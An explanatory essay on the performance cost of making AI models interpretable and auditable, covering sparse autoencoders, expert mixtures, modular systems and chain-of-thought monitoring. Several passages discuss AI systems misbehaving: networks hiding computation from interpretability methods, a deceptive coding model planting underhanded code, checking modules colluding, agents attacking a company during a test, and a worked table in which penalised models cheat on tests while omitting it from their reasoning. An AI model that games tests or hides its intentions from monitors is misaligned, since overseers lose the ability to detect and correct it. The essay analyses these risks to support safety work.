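On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and larger models lost more. When Elhage and colleagues added a LayerNorm after SoLU, the loss disappeared. Models with 10 million to 50 billion parameters then performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size, and training slowed by less than 1%.

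The neurons also looked more readable. Evaluators spent a minute or two on each neuron, without knowing which model it came from, and judged whether one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. The share of neurons that passed rose from about 35% to about 60% in models with up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the largest model, which has 64 layers. With 60 neurons from each model, a difference of nine points could easily be chance.

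LayerNorm subtracts the average from a list of numbers and divides the result by the standard deviation. This returns every list to the same overall size, including lists that SoLU has just shrunk. An invented layer of eight neurons shows the effect:

| Feature | Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| On one neuron | 4, then seven zeros | 3.5, then seven zeros | 2.6, then seven of −0.4 |
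| Spread over four neurons | four 1s, four 0s | four of 0.18, four 0s | four 1s, four −1s |

Elhage and colleagues read the neurons between the two steps, where the spread feature is only about a twentieth as strong as the other one. An auditor would probably dismiss it as noise. LayerNorm then scales both lists to the same overall size, so the rest of the network receives the spread feature at full strength. It stays weak only if a strong neuron is active at the same time.

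Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in their own models. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, the neuron's weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to either word. The check was informal and not blinded, but he thought the effect was too striking to be an accident.

The measured tax of about zero is therefore the tax for making some features readable while others stay hidden. The 30–50% penalty is closer to the tax for preventing features from staying hidden. With that penalty, a developer would need 1.4 to 2 times as many parameters for the same performance, and each token the model produces would cost more by roughly the same factor. Even this may overstate the tax for readability, because Elhage and colleagues originally added LayerNorm to fix problems with the scale of the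 activations, and some of the improvement may have come from fixing those problems.

They had a commercial reason to want a tax of zero. The largest language models already cost millions of dollars to train, and persuading companies to spend millions more for the same performance seemed to them "a tough sell", even if interpretability improved dramatically.

### Gwern's objection

Gwern, an independent writer, responded to SoLU on the forum LessWrong: "The only thing more dangerous than an uninterpretable model is an 'interpretable' model." He asked whether every interpretability method ends up encouraging a network to hide its real computation. He compared this to CycleGAN, an image-translation network that learned to hide information in its output pictures that it later used to reconstruct the originals. He also worried that a method too weak to detect hidden computation would attract citations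 and funding because it would seem to combine readability with full performance.

*Interpretability isn't Free*, a forum post about the objection, gives a simpler reason for suspicion. Training pushes a network to use every neuron as fully as possible. If superposition helps performance, and a new design supposedly removes it without raising the loss, the superposition has probably survived somewhere. Adding neurons would not help, because a network can always reduce its loss slightly by learning finer concepts. A commenter replied that readability might still not reduce performance if modules with clear interfaces helped training escape poor solutions.

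The comparison with CycleGAN seems a little too strong for SoLU, because training rewarded the network only for predicting text, not for fooling anyone. But the researchers kept the version that performed well and still looked readable, which is the kind of selection Gwern describes. They considered SoLU a net improvement because they could now understand many neurons in the first MLP layer, where they had previously made almost no progress. That is a good reason to use SoLU for research, but a weaker reason to rely on it in an audit, where the features that nobody notices matter most.

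Anthropic's researchers have since also become more pessimistic about the readability test. The test uses only a neuron's strongest activations, and they found that a neuron can have one clear meaning when it is strongly active and several others when it is less active.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that Anthropic gave up on building language models whose neurons each have a single meaning. The team had trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which makes superposition impossible, but the neurons still mixed features.

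To see why, suppose that four equally common features, A to D, each predict a different next token, and the model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model assigns the right token a probability of 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ · ln 3, about 0.82 nats. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69 nats. The ambiguous neuron gives a lower loss, so training favors it.

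This argument is about perfect readability. It leaves open how much a design can improve on an ordinary model, and at what price.

### Layers made of many small experts

A mixture of experts splits each MLP layer into many smaller networks, called experts. A small learned router picks a few experts for each token, so the model can store many parameters but use only some at a time. Developers adopted this design for its efficiency, so if it also made models more readable, that gain would carry no interpretability tax.

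There is some evidence that using a mixture of experts makes a model easier to interpret. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found that small mixtures reached a similar loss to dense networks and had less overlap between features, though only on synthetic data. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) examined experts in three existing language models and gave each expert a plain-language description. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. The best scores came from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6% of its experts at a time, the smallest share of the three. These descriptions are useful for showing an auditor what kind of text an expert handles, but they don't show what the expert computes.

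Other designs change the experts to make them easier to interpret. Monet builds a sparse dictionary of features into the experts during training, and MoE-X encourages sparse activity inside each expert. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) changes only where the experts write. In an ordinary mixture, each chosen expert adds to every channel of the residual stream, so the experts' outputs are mixed together. In the wide version, each expert reads the whole input but writes to one channel that no other expert in that layer can write to. Each layer has 768 experts for 768 channels, and the router picks 38 experts for each token.

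To test this on a task with known answers, the researchers generated data from 32 hidden causes and trained dense, ordinary and wide networks to predict it. All three were equally accurate, and the routers in both the ordinary and wide networks learned to choose experts according to the cause. But only the wide network kept the causes largely separate in its output, because the ordinary network mixed them again when it added its experts' outputs.

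Mankash and colleagues then trained language models with 19 layers on 10 billion tokens of scientific text and code. To score readability, they had a language model describe each channel from the passages where the channel was most active, then test the description on other passages. A channel's readability score is (r − q)/(1 − q), where r is the score for how well its own description fits and q is the score for how well a description written for another channel fits. With r = 0.7 and q = 0.4, the channel scores 0.5.

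| Design | Stored parameters | Loss in nats | Readability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 103.5 million | 2.452 | 0.375 |
| Wide experts | 274.2 million | 2.417 | 0.523 |
| Ordinary experts | 363.7 million | 2.22 | 0.268 |

Whether the wide design has a tax depends on which model it is compared with. It is more readable than the dense model and predicts slightly better, with almost the same amount of computation per token, so the tax is negative except for the extra memory it needs. Its loss is about 9% higher than the ordinary mixture's, which corresponds to a compute multiplier of about four under the exponent of 0.06 used earlier.

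The ordinary mixture is the fairer comparison for a developer who already uses one. Part of the gap arises because the ordinary mixture stores a third more parameters and does 3% more computation per token. The multiplier is also only a rough guide, because the exponent comes from different models. Even so, the comparison suggests that the wide design loses most of the improvement that a mixture of experts normally brings over a dense model.

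The ordinary mixture's low readability score does not contradict *The Expert Strikes Back*, because an expert can have a clear speciality even though it shares its output channels with dozens of other experts.

Mankash and colleagues also tested whether changing the channels changes the model's behaviour. After "A right angle is 90", the model predicts "degrees". Adding seven channel values from that prompt to "A rectangle has four" changed the prediction from "sides" to "degrees". In a second test, a detector used 15 channels to recognise requests about making explosives, then added seven stored values to push the model towards refusing. The next word began a refusal for 99 of 100 hazardous requests and nine of 100 harmless ones. The same procedure on the dense model produced two refusals of hazardous requests and none of harmless ones. This is decent evidence that the channels are useful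 for controlling the model, but the second test covers one topic and one word of each answer.

The readability score has the same weakness as the one for SoLU, because it uses only the passages where a channel is most active. The separation also holds only within one layer's output. Attention and later layers can mix the channels again, and nothing makes the inside of an expert readable.

### Tensor-transformers

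Tensor-transformers replace the operations that make an ordinary network's weights hard to analyse. In a standard MLP layer, each neuron has a threshold or curve, so a weight that matters for one input may do nothing for another. A bilinear layer multiplies two weighted sums of the input, with no threshold or curve.

Take a neuron with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and the weighted sums 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 3x₂. Their product is

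2x₁² + 7x₁x₂ + 3x₂².

The 7 describes how the two inputs interact, and it is the same for every input the model receives, so an analyst can read it from the weights without running the model on any text. Doubling the input also multiplies every term by four, so the relative importance of the terms doesn't change. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* used this property to find simple structure in the weights of image classifiers and small language models, and to detect overfitting.

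Attention needs a similar change. It normally uses a softmax to decide how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the tensor version multiplies two simpler attention patterns instead. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, a post by Logan Riggs, tests both changes. He trained four language models of about 500 million parameters on web text, one for each combination of old and new parts, and compared how much data they needed to reach a loss of 3.0. Replacing only the MLP layers made practically no difference, while replacing attention as well raised the data needed by about 4%.

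Riggs's overall estimate is between 15% worse and 10% better than the ordinary design in training time. Even the worst case would delay a developer by only about a month if training compute grows fivefold a year. But the estimate involves a good deal of judgement:

- Ordinary attention ran much faster in the experiment because it has highly optimised software. Riggs assumed that both kinds would take equally long per step.
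- The models with the new attention had about 10% more parameters.
- At a smaller size, the tensor versions did much worse. Riggs suspects that the training settings favoured ordinary attention at that size, but he hasn't checked this with a larger search.
- The new attention could be cheaper on long texts, because its cost can grow in proportion to the length instead of its square. By the post's formulas, with a typical head size of 128, this happens above roughly 16,000 tokens. (The post's figure of 1,600 appears to be a slip.) In exchange, it can represent fewer patterns.

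The larger uncertainty is how much interpretability developers would get in return for the 15%. Each bilinear layer can double the degree of the polynomial, so ten in a row can produce terms that multiply 1,024 inputs together. There are far too many possible terms for anyone to read. Riggs says that interpretability remains unsolved even for these models, and that researchers lack precise definitions of basic notions like a feature or a circuit. He gives the approach a 40% chance of solving the whole problem. He also expects that training the models to be simple enough to read would reduce performance further.

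The 15% penalty is therefore best understood as what a developer gives up for a network that may be easier to make auditable. Riggs argues that a fully readable model could sell even at a tenfold loss of efficiency, but nobody has yet turned such a network into a fully readable model.

### The cost of running a model through a dictionary

Developers can also keep a trained model's architecture and rewrite its activations in a more readable form. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to do this. Its encoder turns a list of activations into a much longer list of feature strengths, almost all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions of the active features. The full set of feature directions is called a dictionary.

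Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a 512-neuron layer of a very small language model. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Their dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 features, and many of these features were much easier to describe than the neurons.

The rebuilt activations are only approximate, so the model performs worse when it has to use them. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, measured this at OpenAI with a 16-million-feature autoencoder for GPT-4. They replaced the activations at one layer, five sixths of the way through the network, with the autoencoder's version. GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of its compute, a result also reported in OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024).

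Another common measure is the share of the damage from setting a layer's activations to zero that the dictionary avoids. Even a poor dictionary scores well on it, because zeroing a whole layer is so destructive. The same GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2%, but if zeroing the layer raised the loss by 10 nats, the remaining 1.8% would still be 0.18 nats, which is a large gap between language models.

A developer who shipped the rewritten GPT-4 would have to train and run both the full model and the dictionary, but would get the performance of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that would put the developer about 17 months behind. This loss comes from rewriting just one layer. OpenAI thought a full map of a frontier model's concepts might need billions or trillions of features, and Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger dictionaries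 for the same accuracy.

Anthropic's more recent *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) measures a different drawback, the size of the rewritten model. Researchers rewrote a whole one-layer transformer as direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The model grew from 2.9 million parameters to about 331 million, and it still needed an error term to reproduce the original exactly. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. Removing 85% raised it by 0.1 and still left about 50 million connections, 17 times the number of parameters in the original.

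Even in a model far smaller than any commercial model, some of the connections are misleading. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token. But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, and other parts of the model outweigh this connection.

### Inspection without replacement

These costs mostly disappear if the dictionary is used only for inspection. The original activations continue through the model and a copy goes to the autoencoder, so performance stays the same, as with other post hoc methods. The developer still pays for the analysts' time and for training the dictionary, which took 40 billion tokens for GPT-4.

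Inspection can also make a model about as readable as some redesigned ones. When Mankash and colleagues trained autoencoders on their dense model, the features scored 0.489 for readability, compared with 0.375 for the model's own channels and 0.523 for the channels of the wide mixture. A firm could therefore get most of the improvement in readability without changing its product. If Arora and colleagues are right that ordinary neurons give equally sparse circuits, the firm may not need an autoencoder for some audits.

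The explanations are less reliable than a readability score suggests. OpenAI acknowledged that many of GPT-4's features were still hard to interpret and that it had no good way to check the interpretations. Gao and colleagues describe an earlier case in which a feature was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word 'stop'" scored well because it covered every case where the feature was active, even though it also covered many where the feature was inactive.

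Inspection also leaves a remainder, the difference between the real activations and the dictionary's version. The model still uses this remainder, but the auditor can't read it, much like the residual in Steerling. The tenfold figure for the GPT-4 dictionary suggests how much the remainder matters. Running the model through the dictionary reduces its performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. A developer who only inspects the model avoids this loss, but the features the auditor can see don't include whatever produces the extra performance at that layer.

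## Systems assembled from separately checked modules

A developer can also build a system from many smaller modules and check each one before connecting them. The profit argument relies partly on this design, because engineers could trace a failure to a single module. The interpretability tax comes mostly from the boundaries between modules. Some proposals make the modules readable, while others only make what passes between them readable.

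### Readable traffic between opaque parts

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that general capability can come from a growing collection of services with bounded tasks, such as translating text or planning a robot's movements, instead of from one agent that does everything. He calls this model of advanced AI "Comprehensive AI Services". Some of the services would build new ones. Developers could test each service separately and have independent systems criticise each other's work.

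Drexler expects deep learning to stay opaque, so he puts the controls at the boundaries between components and doesn't require the components themselves to be readable. For instance, a component can't pass on information it never received, whatever code it uses internally. A monitor can also watch which services a task calls. If a system that organises food production requests a service for synthesising neurotoxins, the monitor can raise an alarm even though nobody can read either network.

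This design has a low interpretability tax but also low coverage, because developers can keep using the most capable networks. Drexler also argued that components would reliably lack abilities far from their tasks, so that a translation system, for example, could not drive a car. That is harder to rely on when the component is a large language model, which has many abilities its current task doesn't need. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler maintained that his abstract model still fitted reality quite well, though the technology had diverged far from anything he anticipated.

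Drexler's later open agency model uses language models directly and separates the roles of proposing plans, criticising them and carrying them out. In drug development, for example, some models would propose plans, others would compare them, and task-specific agents would carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule. The plans must be in a form that other components can act on, so people can usually read them too. Large models can fill any of the roles.

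The main cost is inference. If a developer requests five plans and three criticisms of each, the system makes 20 model calls where a single agent might make one. Drexler thinks merging all the roles into one opaque process would also have high costs for long projects, but he accepts that a single agent may be more efficient for tasks that require fast decisions, such as driving.

Critics of the services model argue that either the modules will be too limited to do what a general system can do, or one of them will be so capable that aligning it is as hard as aligning a general system. Drexler replies that the modules can be extremely capable, because safety comes from having many different ones check each other, and collusion fails if even one of them exposes it. But this protection depends on the checking modules being different from each other, and copies of one language model would probably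 share the same blind spots.

### Building blocks that imitate human reasoning

Conjecture, an AI company, wanted the reasoning inside the system to be understandable as well. Its *Cognitive Emulation* describes the goal as "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work.) *What is Conjecture's research agenda?* explains that a successful system would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess".

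According to Conjecture's *2 Years*, the company breaks a cognitive task into primitive building blocks and makes hybrids of language models and ordinary software that perform each block with "perfect accuracy". It then combines these blocks into more complex tasks. Aiming for perfect accuracy makes sense because errors accumulate. If a task takes 100 steps, each with 99% accuracy, and nothing corrects the mistakes, the whole task succeeds only 37% of the time. With 99.99% accuracy per step, it succeeds 99% of the time.

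Conjecture said it would not share many technical details while other companies were racing to build more powerful systems. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but it leaves outsiders without a matched comparison, so the proposal provides little evidence of the size of the tax.

### Plain code written by language models

Constructability, a proposal from 2024, would replace much of a neural network with ordinary code. People rarely write large AI systems this way because it takes too long, but language models might do it quickly enough. The process would go roughly as follows:

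1. Developers confine a powerful coding model to a laboratory, because nobody can guarantee that it is safe.
2. The model adds a feature or fixes a fault through a pull request, which is a proposed change to a program that reviewers examine before accepting it.
3. People and other models review the change, run tests and try the program in a simulation.
4. Only the audited program leaves the laboratory.

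One precedent is Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft and uses a language model to write new skills as readable functions. Under constructability, reviewers would check all the functions before release and remove dangerous ones, such as those for fighting people. The program would then stop learning, so it could not add unreviewed functions later.

The proposal depends mainly on whether plain code can match what neural networks learn, as its proponents acknowledge. They roughly estimate that someone who learned a new concept every minute for 20 years would know about 10 million concepts. At ten lines per concept, that would take 100 million lines of code, about as many as macOS contains. The number of concepts may be too high because the estimate includes time spent asleep. The assumption of ten lines is more doubtful, since nobody knows how to code the concept of a sarcastic remark in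 even a thousand lines.

Review could also be expensive. The proposal cites SQLite, a widely used database program with 590 lines of tests for every line of code. At that ratio, a program of one million lines would need 590 million lines of tests. Language models could write most of them, but someone would have to check that the tests were good.

A deceptive coding model would make modules harder to check. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers hide malicious behaviour in code that looks innocent, often by making it look like an ordinary mistake. Reviewers would have to exclude practically all bugs to exclude such code completely. Strict style rules would help. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds spacecraft for NASA, requires its C programs to have a checkable limit on almost every loop and forbids functions that call themselves. But these rules also prevent some efficient solutions,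 so they add to the interpretability tax.

### The flower classifier

The proponents tested a small part of the idea on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They chose one class of flower and described it by its parts. One small neural network learned to recognise petals and another the central disk. A further network combined their results to recognise flower heads with 85% accuracy. The complete system then decided whether a photograph belonged to the chosen class.

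The assembled system was right 76% of the time, compared with 92% for an ordinary small network. Half of the photographs belonged to the class, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The assembled system therefore kept about 62% of the ordinary network's advantage over guessing and made three times as many errors.

The post gives an accuracy of 76% and a size of fewer than 1,000 parameters per network, whereas a passage quoted in the comments gives 79% and fewer than 1,000 neurons. The difference in accuracy hardly matters, but the difference in size does, because a network with 1,000 neurons normally has many times more than 1,000 parameters. The ordinary network had 1,000 parameters in both versions, so if the assembled system was much larger, the comparison understates its disadvantage.

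The test shows that separately trained detectors can do much better than chance when combined. It doesn't show how the tax changes with scale, since it covers one class and one very small size of network. The modules were also neural networks, so the test provides almost no evidence about replacing networks with plain code. The team used Segment Anything, a much larger neural network, to divide photographs into regions. A finished system that needed it for every photograph would do an important part of its work outside the small modules.

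Listing the parts may also be a problem. The team asked Claude to extend a list of visual concepts as it saw more images. The results were sensible, but the list grew in proportion to the number of images, and a list that keeps growing is closer to a record of the training data than to an explanation.

### Chess knowledge in readable code

The chess program Stockfish is a much longer test. Its two main parts are a search, which looks ahead through possible moves, and an evaluation, which scores the positions the search reaches. Until 2020 the evaluation was ordinary code that gave points for things chess players recognise, such as extra pieces or a safe king. Volunteers proposed changes, and an automatic system played thousands of games to decide which changes to keep.

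In this way, Stockfish gained more than 700 Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, while its code stayed about the same length. A player rated 700 points above an opponent can expect to score about 98%. Readable code can therefore become superhuman without growing much longer, at least in a game with exact rules and a quick way to test every change. Some of the gain came from better search, so it doesn't measure improvement in the readable evaluation alone.

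In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. In 60,000 fast test games, the version with the network scored 63% against the version with the readable, handwritten evaluation, a difference of about 93 Elo points. If doubling the thinking time is worth about 60 points (an assumed figure), the handwritten version would have needed nearly three times as long per move to keep up. The network was trained on scores from Stockfish's own search, which used the handwritten evaluation.

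The developers kept the handwritten code for another three years, mostly without changing it. They had hoped it would suggest improvements to the network or the search, but it didn't. They removed it in July 2023. They considered it probably the best evaluation of its kind, but by then it added only about 2 Elo points and made up roughly a quarter of the code they had to maintain.

Stockfish's developers had little reason to accept any interpretability tax. The program exists to win games, nobody gets hurt if it misjudges a position, and no regulator requires an explanation of its moves. A bank or hospital might well have kept the readable version. Stockfish is still modular. The search remains ordinary code, and the evaluation module does the same job as before, but its workings are now opaque. The developers can test the module thoroughly by playing games, which is the kind of control Drexler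 had in mind.

### Readable checkpoints between neural steps

More recently, *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) proposes keeping neural networks for the steps where they work best and placing several checkpoints between those steps. Each checkpoint holds values that people can understand, and later steps depend on those values to produce the output, so changing a value changes the result.

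Yang gives the example of a system that handles refund requests, with an audit at the point where it sets the amount. Suppose a customer paid $80 for a pair of shoes (the numbers here are invented). A neural network processes the complaint and fills in the order, the reason and a refund of $800. A simple rule compares the refund with the price and blocks the payment. An auditor can then correct the amount to $80, and the rest of the system continues from there. The checkpoint would not help if the network had misinterpreted the complaint but filled in a plausible reason.

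Yang proposes making a network readable at more than one checkpoint while leaving most of it unconstrained. Yang argues that with a single checkpoint, an auditor cannot tell which earlier step caused an error, and that making every part readable would go too far because networks rely on superposition to store many concepts. Leaving most of the network unconstrained should keep the interpretability tax down, but Yang's position paper includes no experiments and gives no figures for accuracy or compute.

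Three problems remain open. First, the system needs a set of symbols broad enough for everything a language model discusses. Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s to write down general knowledge by hand, shows how hard this is. Second, developers need a general way to connect the neural and symbolic parts, because existing designs mostly follow a fixed procedure for one task. Third, they have to decide which knowledge belongs in rules, which suit questions with definite answers, such as whether a formula has correct syntax, better than matters of degree, such as whether two words are near-synonyms.

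### Modules that developers can train or remove separately

FlexOlmo, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, is a test of whether training parts of a model separately lowers performance. Each data owner trains an expert on its own data alongside a fixed copy of a shared public model. The developers then combine the experts without training them together. Each expert comes from a known collection of data and a user can leave it out, unlike the experts inside a single layer that Mankash and colleagues studied.

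The largest version of FlexOlmo has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion of them for each token. On 31 tasks, the combined model improved on the public model by an average of 41%. It also did better than an ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data with the same compute, so separate training had no tax in that comparison. But all the experts start from one model that had ordinary end-to-end training, so FlexOlmo doesn't show that developers could build everything separately. The model is also fairly expensive to run because it uses more than half of its parameters for every token.

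An auditor learns where an expert module's knowledge came from, but not what the module computes. This still helps the auditor check whether a model depends on a certain hospital's records.

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, creates a removable module within a single network. A developer labels some of the training text, for example as virology, and training on that text updates only a chosen set of parameters. The virology knowledge collects in those parameters, which the developer can later delete. Related unlabelled text often strengthens the same parameters, because they already help to predict it.

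A 2025 refinement, selective gradient masking, removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Recovering that knowledge through further training took seven times as many steps as it did after an older method that removes knowledge from a finished model. The compute penalty on general text was only a few percent. Even a 10% penalty would delay a developer by only three weeks if training compute grows fivefold a year. The tax could be higher for knowledge that other subjects depend on more heavily, and the tests are weak evidence about models thousands of times larger.

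Deleting a module is a good test of what it does, since the module's ability should disappear and the other abilities should remain. But the modules cover only the subjects that the developer thought to label, and the rest of the network is as opaque as before.

### What separate training gives up

End-to-end training adjusts every part of a system together to improve the final result, whereas a separately built module can be optimized only for the target its designer chose. Suppose a car's vision module outputs only the position and speed of each pedestrian. The driving module then does not receive any information about where a pedestrian is looking. A network trained end to end could keep that information because it helps predict who will step into the road.

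In a discussion of *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment*, a 2020 post by Daniel Filan, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah agreed that developers could understand a system if they built small modules, understood them and then used them to make larger ones. But he thought that building modules one at a time would make the system much less competitive.

Filan's own plan was to train the whole network together, with a penalty that encourages readable structure. He hoped for little or no loss of performance, partly because many different models perform about equally well. Shah compared this argument to saying that there are many NBA players, so some must be short. He also pointed to results from a study Filan had cited, which trained networks to resemble small decision trees. On recognising a type of speech sound, the neural network scored about 0.95 and the tree about 0.75, on a scale where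 guessing gives 0.5.

A developer who trains the network as a whole also has to understand it afterwards. Shah estimated that researchers had spent about ten person-years on understanding a single image classifier. At $250,000 per person-year, that is $2.5 million, or 50,000 times the $50 it cost to train such a model. He accepted that the ratio should be lower, because the $50 excluded data collection, researchers' time and failed attempts. His rough adjustments for these, by factors of ten, two and two, reduce it to 1,250. He thought even a ratio of 100 would be prohibitive.

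Filan replied that researchers had learned from the early work what to look for, so later models should be easier to understand. He also argued that training costs grow faster than the number of parameters, roughly as its 1.6th power. If the work of understanding a model grows only in proportion to its parameters, then a model with ten times as many parameters costs about 40 times as much to train but takes only ten times as much work to understand. Relative to the cost of training, the work of understanding falls by a factor of four. Shah found the exponent reasonable but doubted that the work of understanding would grow so slowly, because more capable models may use concepts that people don't have.

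Drexler answers the end-to-end objection by arguing that a general system has many tasks, and one training process would not serve all of them well. A driving system rarely sees a child chase a ball into the road, but a separate model of human behaviour could learn about it from playgrounds. This is a good argument for reusing specialised components but a weaker one against large networks, which have since learned conversation, programming and many other tasks together.

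Shah suggested a compromise in which developers train a moderately capable system end to end, find out what its modules do, and reuse them to train a more capable one. FlexOlmo similarly builds on a shared starting model, though nobody has to understand that model before adding experts. Shah's compromise would probably have a lower tax than building every module from nothing, but someone would still have to pay for the analysis at each stage.

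### Readable parts in an unreadable whole

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects that a system built from interpretable parts may not be interpretable itself. Each neuron in a neural network multiplies some numbers, adds them up and applies a simple function, yet nobody can say what most of a large network is doing. A program with 100 million readable lines could have the same problem. Helpful names may make it worse, because a function called "check safety" looks understandable even if it does something else.

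Modules that work separately can also fail when combined. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program reported thruster impulse (force multiplied by time) in US customary units and another used the figures as if they were metric. The number of pairs of modules that might interfere with each other grows much faster than the number of modules, from 4,950 pairs in a system of 100 modules to almost half a million in a system of 1,000.

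Filan replies that people have a useful understanding of laptops even though nobody understands every part at once. One group of engineers understands the processor and another the screen, and each relies on a simpler description of the other's work. This works when the parts interact in only a few ways and the descriptions are accurate. Drexler accepts that some combinations of components will behave unexpectedly, but expects developers to learn which designs to avoid.

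Shah doubts that the descriptions can be accurate enough. Every simplified description of a module leaves something out, and the omissions may matter more as engineers build one layer of description on another. Filan suggested retraining each module to fit its description more closely. He hoped that if the modules were trained independently, their remaining errors would be unrelated and would make the system somewhat worse rather than cause a disaster.

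How much protection a second module adds depends heavily on whether the modules' errors are independent. Suppose two modules check a payment and each misses 1% of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same fault only 0.01% of the time. If half of each module's misses have a common cause, such as a mistake in the data they both learned from, the rate is about 0.5%, or 50 times higher. A developer who uses the same language model to write and review every module should expect some common causes, and testing the modules separately would not show how often they fail together.

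## Readable chains of thought at OpenAI

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought is an auditable component already in commercial use. A person or another model can read it and compare it with what the model did. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*).

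The chain of thought shows only part of the model's computation. The model produces each token in a single forward pass, which is as opaque as in any other transformer. But the text carries results from one pass to the next, so a task that needs more steps than one pass allows usually leaves a written trace.

Developers got readable chains of thought without constraining the network, because models learned to write from human text and reason better when they write more. The initial interpretability tax was therefore close to zero. The later tax comes from keeping the text informative while developers look for cheaper ways to train and run models.

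### What training does to the text

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the text of high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader is often an automatic test or another language model. If it scores only the answer, training changes the reasoning in whatever way helps the model reach good answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a chain of thought trained this way as a private space where the model can write anything without punishment. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, points out that the reasoning may therefore contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave.

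A developer might want to use this information in training by penalising attempts in which a monitor finds signs of cheating. The trouble is that a model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not writing about it. Suppose a coding model gets 1 point for passing a set of tests and loses 0.8 points if the monitor reports it:

| Invented behaviour | Passes the tests | Monitor reports it | Average score |
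|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 30% | 0% | 0.30 |
| Cheats and mentions it | 100% | 90% | 0.28 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 100% | 10% | 0.92 |

The penalty makes open cheating slightly worse than honesty, but makes silent cheating by far the best option. Without the penalty, both kinds of cheating score 1, so nothing in training favours leaving out the admission. A developer who keeps the monitor's verdict out of training can still use it to find problems, but has to fix them another way, such as by writing tests that are harder to cheat.

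### The cost of not grading the reasoning

OpenAI tries to detect and prevent grading of a model's chain of thought (CoT) during reinforcement learning (RL), but it has done such grading by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how graders could see the reasoning of several recent OpenAI models during part of their training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI discovered this after building a system that automatically detects such grading and applying it to past training runs.

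The accident gives a rough idea of what OpenAI loses by hiding the reasoning from graders. Access to it had no easily measured effect on their scores, and if the scores are nearly the same either way, OpenAI loses almost nothing by hiding it. But nobody had set up these graders to look for bad reasoning. A grader designed to penalise an intention to cheat would change the scores more, and it might produce a better-behaved model, at least until the model learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning. The value of using such graders is unknown, but there is no sign that OpenAI loses measurable performance by forgoing them.

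Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI that the accident had probably done little harm. Its reviewer thought OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern about deploying the models. The remaining doubt is partly about scale. The reviewer guessed that a training run involved ten trillion tokens. If so, and if access to the reasoning changed 1% of the affected scores, those changes would have influenced the training on up to 1.5 billion tokens. A rare habit, such as mentioning a worrying goal once in a thousand attempts, could disappear without changing the average results.

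Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists several incidents in which Anthropic made the same mistake. In one of them, a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward signal for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore both seem to accept that chains of thought should be kept out of the reward signal, and the visible burden is the engineering work needed to do so.

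However, following the rule may not be enough. Redwood Research notes that training on answers can also change how a model reasons, and that developers train new models partly on text from older ones, so a new model could learn uninformative reasoning from an older one. Preventing these effects might require changes to training that do reduce performance.

### The monitorability tax

OpenAI introduced the term "monitorability tax" in December 2025 for the cost of choosing a model that is easier to monitor. Its definition of monitorability includes any information a monitor might use, such as actions and activations, but its experiments focused on the chain of thought.

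The researchers built 13 evaluations of three kinds, covering 24 environments in total. Intervention tests change the task, for example by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the answer. Process tests use problems with only a few possible solutions and check whether the monitor can identify the one the model used. Outcome tests check whether the monitor can predict something measurable about the result, such as whether the model cheated.

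The main score is the share of real cases the monitor catches times the share of other cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, because it clears nothing.

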